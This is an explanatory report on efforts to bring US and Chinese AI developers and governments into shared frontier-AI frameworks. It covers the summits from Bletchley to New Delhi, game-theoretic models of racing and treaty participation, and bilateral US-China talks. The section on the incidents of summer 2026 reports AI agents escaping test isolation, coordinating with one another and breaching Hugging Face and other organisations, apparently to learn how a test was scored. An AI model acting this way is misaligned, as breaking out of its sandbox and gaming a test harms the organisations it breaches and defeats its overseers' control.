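# Bringing rival AI developers and states into shared multilateral frameworks for frontier AI

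## The parties, and the frameworks they have accepted so far

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train these models. They compete hard with one another, as do their governments. Since 2023, states and companies have tried to agree on common frameworks, meaning rules, standards or procedures that several parties accept, whether or not they are legally binding. Dozens of governments have signed such frameworks, but none that both the United States and China support limits how anyone trains or releases a frontier model.

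The frontier also moves. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by governments meeting in England, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". As those models change, a framework may come to need companies that it could previously leave out.

### Who would have to take part

The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. If only some of them accept a limit, the rest can sell what the others hold back. The US and Chinese governments matter because they can turn one company's promise into a rule for all its domestic competitors, and because each wants its own side to stay ahead. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the two countries control roughly 90% of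 the world's AI computing infrastructure. This share is the simplest argument for excluding everyone else from negotiations.

It is not quite enough, because the two depend on others for hardware. The American company Nvidia designs the chips most developers prefer, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, relying on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. To keep advanced chips from a hold-out (a state or company whose participation matters but which has not joined), members of a framework would need the cooperation of these suppliers and the governments that license their exports.

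States that host data centres have a different kind of leverage, because they have legal authority over the buildings and the power supply. They can let inspectors in, or let a developer carry on a training run that its home government has forbidden. More states are becoming hosts. Nolan reported, for example, that India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years.

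Countries that mainly buy the models have less bargaining power. They can set rules for entering their market, but they also need the product, and they have little leverage without access to the switch that turns it off. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued in New Delhi that any government or hospital relying on AI needs its own access to that switch.

### What a framework could govern

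Rules could apply at several points in a model's life. Training is the long computation, on thousands of chips, that turns data into a model. Governments could cap the size of that computation or require certain safeguards before it begins. Testing measures what the trained model can do, for instance whether it gives real help to someone making a chemical weapon. The hard questions are who runs the tests and how much the developer has to show the testers. A rule on release could delay a model, restrict it to vetted customers, or forbid the developer to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which nobody can recall once others have copied them. Finally, the parties could promise to tell one another when a system causes harm or gets out of control. Incident reporting is the easiest rule to accept, since no one gives up a product or a lead by doing it.

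The number of parties varies too. A bilateral arrangement joins two states, as does the AI safety channel that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A minilateral arrangement joins a small group whose members choose who can take part, based on a shared purpose. An example is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition for securing the supply chains behind AI. Ten of its participants signed a joint declaration on 15 November 2026 (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). A multilateral framework brings many states under common rules and usually stays open to any state that accepts them, as the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 did with some 90 countries.

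An agreement's legal force is separate from its size. A binding agreement, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, creates legal duties. The European Union's AI Act is the law of a single bloc, but it binds any company that sells AI there. A voluntary agreement relies on reputation and goodwill. Six American companies signed one with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence", or SI, has been the US government's term for AI since that month). The accord, which no court can enforce, covers internal controls and outside audits, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

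### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The broadest attempts at agreement have come from a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. All 28 states represented there, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration created no enforceable obligations, but its signatories accepted that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together and to build national policies that could differ with national circumstances.

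On the second day, a smaller group also met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that it brought together leaders of ten states and the European Union with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China was not in that group. So almost from the start of the series, governments and developers took up the practical work in an inner circle.

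The same ten states and the European Union were the parties to the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' first-day texts covered cooperation among publicly backed safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, and 16 companies signed their own voluntary safety commitments that day. On the second day, ministers of 27 states and the European Union went further than anyone had at Bletchley by agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning the point at which a model's capabilities become too dangerous without safeguards. Their examples were help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight.

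China did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says Chinese officials attended in person and joined the day's discussions on safety, but it doesn't explain why China didn't sign. Brazil and Ireland, which were both at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories. China may have left once the talk turned to thresholds, or it may have objected to a process that a group of US partners had set up without it. The record is consistent with either explanation.

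At the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, China signed the joint statement after staying out of the previous summit's. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had joined the previous statement, refused to sign. Press counts of the signatories vary from 60 to 61. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

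The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and too little on the hard questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the declaration. The American government gave no official reason, the Law Gazette noted. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relayed reports that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity.

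Both hold-outs endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Nolan reported 88 when the summit closed, so a few endorsements probably came in late. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia are all on the list. Pakistan and Taiwan are missing, as are Nigeria and Türkiye, the only absentees among the states from Bletchley. The ministry does not explain the absences.

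Iran and Israel both signed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, but the signatories gave up very little. The text is a few pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times, but never uses "frontier", "safety" or "risk". Most of it concerns access to computing, skills, energy use and scientific cooperation. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

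The New Delhi text also helps explain the refusals in Paris. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their support for two United Nations projects, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and had acknowledged the work of half a dozen other international bodies. The New Delhi text names no such body and includes a phrase about respecting national sovereignty, which fits the reported American objection well. The British objection is harder to reconcile with it, because Britain found that the Paris text had too little on governance and security, then endorsed the New Delhi text, which has less on both.

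The United States and China have signed the same summit text twice, in 2023 and in 2026, and neither text required them to do anything specific. The United States signed in New Delhi without changing its position on global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight in his speech there and invited other countries to build on American technology. Trump likewise told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi asked for closer coordination to keep it under human control, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

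### The incidents of summer 2026

People calling for an agreement now cite a series of incidents that happened between New Delhi and Shenzhen. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help) broke out of a hacking test at OpenAI and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI described the incident in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that had been running with faulty settings since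 April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Veja later wrote that OpenAI's agents had also broken into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, though the Associated Press wrote only that they had "probed" the American ones. The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened during the developers' own tests, so a framework that governed only the release of finished models would not have prevented them.

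New proposals followed within weeks. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November, six states and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, with promises of some independent testing and early warning. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not join (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign Pax Silica's new declaration within days (News, 2026, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*).

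**Main frameworks in force or on offer, December 2026**

| Framework | Members | Notable absentees | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 29 states, EU | Russia | Voluntary |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 states, EU | China | Voluntary |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 16 companies at signing | No state is a party | Voluntary |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | 58 states, EU, African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | Voluntary |
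| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 90 states, EU, one UN agency | Nigeria, Pakistan, Taiwan, Türkiye | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states; covers companies selling there | United States, China | Binding |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | None formally; Washington rejects central oversight | Advisory |
| US–China AI incident channel (2026) | United States, China | All other states | Political agreement; details still open in November |
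| White House Accord (2026) | US president, six US companies | All Chinese developers | Voluntary |
| Pax Silica, San Francisco Declaration (2026) | Ten states at signing | China | Political declaration |
| Paris Call (2026) | Six states, ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Voluntary |

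## How a party decides whether joining is worth it

A government deciding whether to join a framework has to compare what it would get by joining with what it would get by staying out, and both depend on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, makes the comparison explicit by giving each outcome a payoff. The payoffs used here are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but they show what the decision depends on.

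### Two rivals

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to hold back their frontier developers or let them race. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0.

Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 8 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both race, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 6. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint alone does not change the outcome, since each state would still gain by breaking it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing towards human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it.

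Now suppose that either state's racing can cause an accident that hurts both. Each state's expected loss (the probability of the accident times the harm) is 3 whenever at least one of them races.

**Payoff to one state (illustrative)**

| Its own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races | Rival restrains, with accident loss | Rival races, with accident loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | 0 | 6 | −3 |
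| Race | 8 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

If the rival races, racing is still the better reply, because the state bears the accident loss either way. But if the rival holds back, the state now gets 6 by holding back and only 5 by racing. This is a different game, called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to bring down a stag. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race.

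Which of them a state should aim for depends on how much it trusts its rival. If *p* is the probability it gives to the rival holding back, restraint is worth 6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 5*p* − (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. At 60%, racing is slightly better (2.6 against 2.4), and at 70%, restraint is slightly better (3.3 against 3.2).

With the other payoffs unchanged, the minimum level of trust a state needs to join is 2 divided by the accident loss. That is one half for a loss of 4 and one fifth for a loss of 10. If the loss is below 2, no amount of trust is enough. A state's decision therefore depends on how large it believes the shared danger is and how much it trusts its rival.

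Suppose one government puts the loss from an accident at 3 but thinks its rival puts it at 1. It will expect the rival to race, and will race too, because −1 is better than −3. So both will hold back only if each fears an accident and believes that the other does too. Even a declaration like Bletchley's therefore has some value, because both governments signed the same warning, although it required nothing of them.

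*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses a similar contest between two states and works out how much a state must stand to lose from racing before pausing serves its own interest. It credits Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the argument that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

That conclusion depends on how the risks combine, as *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) shows for AI systems that improve themselves. A high enough risk produces a stag hunt if two racers are no more dangerous than one, but no level of risk does if each racer adds its own. When each adds its own, a low risk makes racing good for everyone, a moderate one creates a prisoner's dilemma, and a high one makes racing a bad idea even for a self-interested state. The example above becomes the high-risk case if each racer adds a separate loss of 3. Racing against a racer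 then yields −4 and restraint yields −3, so neither state needs to trust the other. The paper tentatively suggests that the real situation lies somewhere between these two ways of combining risk.

The game can also be harsher than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 each if both develop safely, so without a risk of disaster they have no reason to agree to develop safely. Over the whole race, they can expect 59 each if both are always safe, or 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster if both are always unsafe. Both therefore do better by being safe only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%, and a player who thinks it is lower has no reason to negotiate.

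Different rules in a framework also pose different problems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from having one standard but may disagree about whose to use. On that view, a state can sensibly accept a common format for incident reports while refusing a cap on training.

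### Ten states and one treaty

When there are more parties, a state may also be tempted to free ride, leaving restraint to the others while still enjoying the lower risk. The economist Scott Barrett built the standard models of this problem for environmental treaties. They start from a fact that Barrett (1994) stressed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, which is that no third party can enforce such a treaty. The treaty has to hold together through the states' own interests.

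Suppose there are ten equal states, and each state that restrains itself gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, itself included. No state will restrain itself alone, because it would give up 3.5 to gain 1. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) assumes that the states inside a treaty choose what is best for them as a group, while each state outside chooses what is best for itself.

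Three members would not restrain themselves, since each would receive 3 and give up 3.5. Four members would, because each receives 4 and comes out 0.5 ahead. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the one that left drops from 0.5 to nothing, so all four stay. A fifth state stays out because it already receives 4 without joining, whereas if it joined it would receive 5, give up 3.5 and be left with 1.5.

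**Payoffs by number of states that restrain themselves (illustrative)**

| States restraining | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none) | 65 |

The four-member treaty gives the ten states a total payoff of 26, and full participation would give them 65. The ten cannot secure full participation by agreeing to abandon restraint if anyone leaves, because the threat is not credible. If one state left, the remaining nine would get 5.5 each by continuing their restraint and nothing by abandoning it, so they would continue. The threat works in a group of four because the three remaining states would be better off abandoning restraint. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if those who must carry it out could not do better, individually or together, by not doing so.

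Barrett's more discouraging result is that large treaties hold together when there is little to gain from them. If the cost of restraint in the example rises to 9.5, all ten states join and stay, but their total gain is only 5. If the cost falls to 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 85, but the stable treaty has only two members and the total gain is 17. Barrett found that cooperation can fail among as few as three countries on some problems and hold among 200 on others. If restraint on frontier AI costs little compared with the danger it removes, the incentive to free-ride is strong.

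Members can make joining more attractive by offering something outsiders don't get, such as access to advanced chips, or by penalizing states that stay out. Joining leaves a state 2.5 worse off (it gives up 3.5 and gains 1), so an outsider joins once the reward for members and the penalty for outsiders together reach 2.5. Any mix of the two that adds up to 2.5 has the same effect on the outsider. The mix matters to members because they use their own resources every time they give a reward, but use them on a penalty only if someone stays out.

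Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may be enough to bring about full cooperation, in which case nobody has to restrict trade. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer included such a threat. This result also depends on a participation threshold, a minimum number of parties that must join before the agreement takes effect.

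The threshold matters because a small group can impose only a weak penalty. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that excludes it. It then takes five members to impose the necessary penalty of 2.5. If states expect few others to join, few will, even though all would join if they expected enough others to. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, concluded that tying a shared benefit to trade produces, at best, a coordination game of this sort. A threshold helps because no state is bound until enough have joined. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, showed that even states with a reason to free-ride will agree to a threshold, which helps explain why most environmental treaties have one.

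Members must also be willing to impose the penalty, which is where the scheme is most likely to fail for AI. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differed in their energy needs and exposure to damage. Depending partly on how unequal the groups were, the threat of an embargo could secure a global agreement or be unnecessary, useless or even harmful. An AI hold-out with a large market can retaliate, and members may then lose more from imposing the penalty than they would gain from the hold-out's participation.

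### Strict terms or many members

Rewards and penalties are limited, so the people drafting a framework also have to decide how much to ask for. Suppose the ten states can threaten outsiders with a loss of at most 1.5, which is too little to close the gap of 2.5 under strict terms. Under a treaty half as strict, each member loses 1.75 by complying and gives every state 0.5, so the gap is only 1.25. All ten join, and their total net gain is 32.5, compared with at most 26 across the ten states when four join under strict terms. If the states could raise the threat to 2.5, all ten would join the strict treaty and the total would be twice as large.

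Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measured a treaty's depth, and so the burden of joining it, by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Other scholars had noticed that states nearly always keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compared this to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes without considering how hard the music was. Perhaps states comply so well because they mostly sign treaties that require little change.

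In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. To sustain a 5% cut, each must be ready to punish a violation for two periods. Deeper cuts require longer punishments because the temptation to defect grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

There may be a trade-off between strict terms and wide membership. If an agreement leaves out the states that would often defect, the rest can set and enforce a higher standard. Downs and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason why deep agreements tend to have few members, but they answered "We do not know" when they asked whether states must choose between strict terms and wide membership.

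Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, found that admitting more states need not make an agreement shallower, unless every member has to follow the same policy. If eleven states vote on a single pollution limit, the state with the middle preference gets its way. Ranked from the keenest on cutting pollution to the least keen, that is the sixth state if all eleven belong, but the third if only the keenest five do. Adding reluctant members therefore loosens everyone's limit. But many treaties let members accept different obligations, as the Kyoto Protocol did with its emission targets, and then letting in a reluctant state need not loosen anyone else's.

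This helps a framework on AI because the parties have such different things to contribute. The states with frontier developers could accept limits on training, states with data centres could admit inspectors, and chip suppliers could agree on export licences. Adding another state with data centres would not weaken the limit on training. A uniform agreement also wastes incentives, as Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, because it offers every state the same deal however hard it would find compliance. Separate deals avoid this waste, but somebody has to negotiate each one.

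The largest test of the trade-off among these studies partly supports it. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Specific obligations reduced the number of states that ratified, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Offers of financial or technical help and procedures for settling disputes both raised ratifications substantially.

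So governments may dislike firm numbers more than they dislike inspectors, though this evidence can't show whether that holds for AI. As Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge, the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty, so a sample of finished treaties leaves them out. An inspector of frontier developers would also come much closer to military and commercial secrets than one who counts emissions.

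The trade-off may also weaken over time. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) drew on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements to argue that a group can greatly reduce it by starting small and admitting members in sequence. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that it affects the first agreement among a group of countries but should disappear in later ones.

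### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk competing teams would choose to take, whereas the models so far treat the danger as given. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

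Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that number is 1 or more. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the chosen safety level.

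With *μ* and enmity *e* both at 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face 80%. Halving the enmity lowers these to zero and 60%. A framework could therefore help either by merging rival projects or by sharing the benefits so that losing the race hurts less. Each measure gives a developer a reason to join even if it cares mainly about its own prospects.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For two teams with full enmity and a *μ* of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows anything about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. Once the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. With low enmity and a small *μ*, however, open information can be safer than private information.

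This creates a problem for any framework that relies on openness. In the two-rival game, restraint depends on being confident about what the rival is doing, but here, knowing how capable the rival is makes things worse. These are different kinds of information, and inspectors could in principle confirm that a company is keeping to a limit without revealing how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

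Their model also assumes that a disaster hurts every competitor equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A company that expected the harm to fall mainly on other people would cut more corners than the model predicts. This is one reason to treat a government's decision separately from the decisions of the companies it regulates.

### Where the models misfit AI

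The largest doubt is about how much a state would gain by racing alone. If the first state to build a far more capable AI gained a lasting advantage over all others (a decisive lead), racing alone might be worth 20 instead of 8. An accident loss of 3 would still leave 17, so racing would again be the better choice whatever the other side does. The loss would have to exceed 14 before restraint could become the better choice when the other side also holds back.

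*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the most extreme case. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hits both players, and under these conditions the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether they race. In the two-rival game, for example, a state that is certain its rival will race bears the accident loss whatever it does, so racing beats restraint by 2 whether the loss is 3 or 300. The paper describes a "suicide region" in which both players race even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had built the system. This region grows as the danger increases.

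A state can question the case for racing in two ways. It can doubt the prize, since *Against racing to AGI* argues that states may overestimate what the winner would get. It can also doubt that its rival will race whatever it does, since the same paper argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to the decision only while neither side can give the other good reason to expect restraint. If each side could check the other's compliance with an agreement, the size of the catastrophe would matter again, though with a large enough prize even that would not be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

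States may care about their position relative to rivals as well as their own payoff. Political scientists have long treated this concern with relative gains as a reason to expect little cooperation. Suppose each of the two rivals subtracts a fifth of the other's payoff from its own. With an accident loss of 3, mutual restraint is then worth 4.8 to each and racing alone is worth 5.6, so mutual restraint fails. The same happens at any weight above one ninth.

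A bigger shared danger can make up for this, and with a weight of one fifth, the loss has to exceed 4 rather than 2. But no shared danger would persuade a state that cared only about the gap between itself and its rival, because an accident that hurts both equally leaves the gap unchanged. Few governments can care only about the gap, since their own citizens would be among the victims. How much weight Washington and Beijing put on it is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the models.

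Barrett's assumption that restraint has a fixed cost also fits frontier AI awkwardly. Much of the cost comes from losing ground to competitors, so it should fall when they hold back too. Suppose it starts at 3.5 and drops by 0.5 for every other state that has joined. With six states inside, the seventh would face a cost of 0.5 for a benefit of 1 and would join without any reward. Barrett allowed only for a milder version of this effect, in which the cost falls as others join but never enough for a state to choose restraint on its own. Even in the stronger version, the first states have to join when restraint costs the most.

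Finally, the parties are very unequal. If the United States and China control as much of the world's AI computing as Nolan reported, a coalition of those two could remove most of the danger, while a coalition of any four other states would remove very little. Of the two, the leading state gives up more by stopping, and the trailing state may see any limit as a way to keep it behind. The title of the race experiment identifies falling behind as a cause of unsafe development, which suggests that the trailing party may be harder to keep to an agreement.

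Inequality between countries can also help a coalition last. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg modelled climate treaties among unlike countries and found that much larger coalitions could last than earlier models had allowed. Their model is calibrated to energy and climate, so AI negotiators can't use its numbers. Still, a state that values restraint more than its rival does can pay the rival to hold back, and with only two parties it is easy to tell which one would pay.

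## Why the United States and China negotiate in a pair

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them could achieve much of what a global one would. They have discussed AI directly since 2024, first through officials in Geneva and later through their presidents. By the end of November 2026, these talks had produced two understandings about human control of weapons, a dialogue that both governments had announced, and a plan for an incident channel that neither had shown to be working.

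### What a pair offers a leading power

A text that needs every party's consent becomes harder to agree on as more parties join. If each government independently had a 90% chance of accepting a given draft, two governments would both accept it 81% of the time, but all 29 original parties to the Bletchley Declaration would accept it only about 5% of the time. The gap is smaller in practice because negotiators trade concessions, but each additional party can still block the text.

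Officials in Washington justify negotiating only with China by arguing that no other country matters as much in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump also portrayed the two countries as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

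Negotiating as a pair also gives each side control over the agenda. When Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents in September, he kept export controls on chips out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. In a larger forum, countries that cannot buy the chips or that depend on open models would probably raise those subjects.

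In May, Bessent said that Washington would build American values and best practices into AI models and then spread them abroad, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

Secrecy is harder to document as a motive because neither government has named it. But an American executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes the classification to a fear that published thresholds would reveal American offensive and defensive capabilities. An official with that worry will say more to one counterpart than to ninety. According to Reuters sources cited by VOA (2026), the two sides had, up to mid-November, communicated about serious incidents mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

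The two governments can also link AI to other issues they negotiate. Their September understanding on AI was one of eight outcomes, which also covered trade, Iran's nuclear programme and military cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. Bessent also runs the trade negotiations. In principle, one side could offer lower tariffs in exchange for steps on AI, which is much easier to arrange between two governments than among thirty. However, no published text makes any step on AI conditional on a trade concession.

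Such links also carry a risk, because a trade dispute can delay the AI talks. The two countries' tariff truce is due to expire by 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

Washington has been most explicit about avoiding obligations to other states. A bilateral channel needs no secretariat and gives no third state a vote. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the post and notes that Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

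Beijing is in a more awkward position because it calls for global rules centred on the United Nations while also talking privately with Washington. Asked on 16 November about Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. Yet in September, Beijing had called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

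China reconciles the two by presenting negotiation in a pair as a benefit to other countries. A spokesman said in May that the countries, as "two leading AI powers", needed to work together so that AI would contribute to the common welfare of the international community (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Negotiating in a pair also gives Beijing standing. The Fudan analysis interpreted Bessent's remarks in May as the first public American acknowledgement that China was a peer in AI, although Bessent also described the Chinese as "substantially behind us".

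### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The talks grew out of a commitment Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2023, according to China-US Focus (2024). On 14 May 2024, officials met in Geneva for the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China sent its Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so neither side put its arms-control officials in charge.

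The two sides agreed on very little. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that they acknowledged AI's opportunities and risks and the need for global governance, but produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both wanted to continue.

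In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this statement. A mid-2026 Asia Society analysis called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The affirmation was what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement, because a government with no plan to automate a nuclear launch could comply without changing anything. It also left open how much of the work leading up to a launch decision a machine may do, so a president with four minutes to act on a warning from an AI system would still be in control under its wording.

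The planned second round never took place. Asia Society blames the staffing, because generalist diplomats ran the Geneva channel without the institutions that could test frontier models or had authority over them. A simpler explanation is that the Trump administration took office in January 2025 and didn't schedule the meeting. With only one case, it is hard to say whether better staffing would have saved the channel. But a dialogue that depends on a few political appointees is easy to drop when they leave.

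### Beijing, May 2026

By the time Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, advances in AI models had changed the case for talks between the two countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the newest American models had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. A model from either country could then do catastrophic harm anywhere.

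Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and that they would draw up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". This subject made agreement easier because both governments lose if criminals use a frontier model against the banking system, and neither has to give up a military advantage to prevent it. In the two-rival game, this means that each side has little to gain from defecting.

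He also said that the United States could hold the talks because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in guardrails because of this lead. The size of the lead depends on the measure. A Stanford report cited in the Fudan analysis found that in March 2026 the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular public ranking, while private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States.

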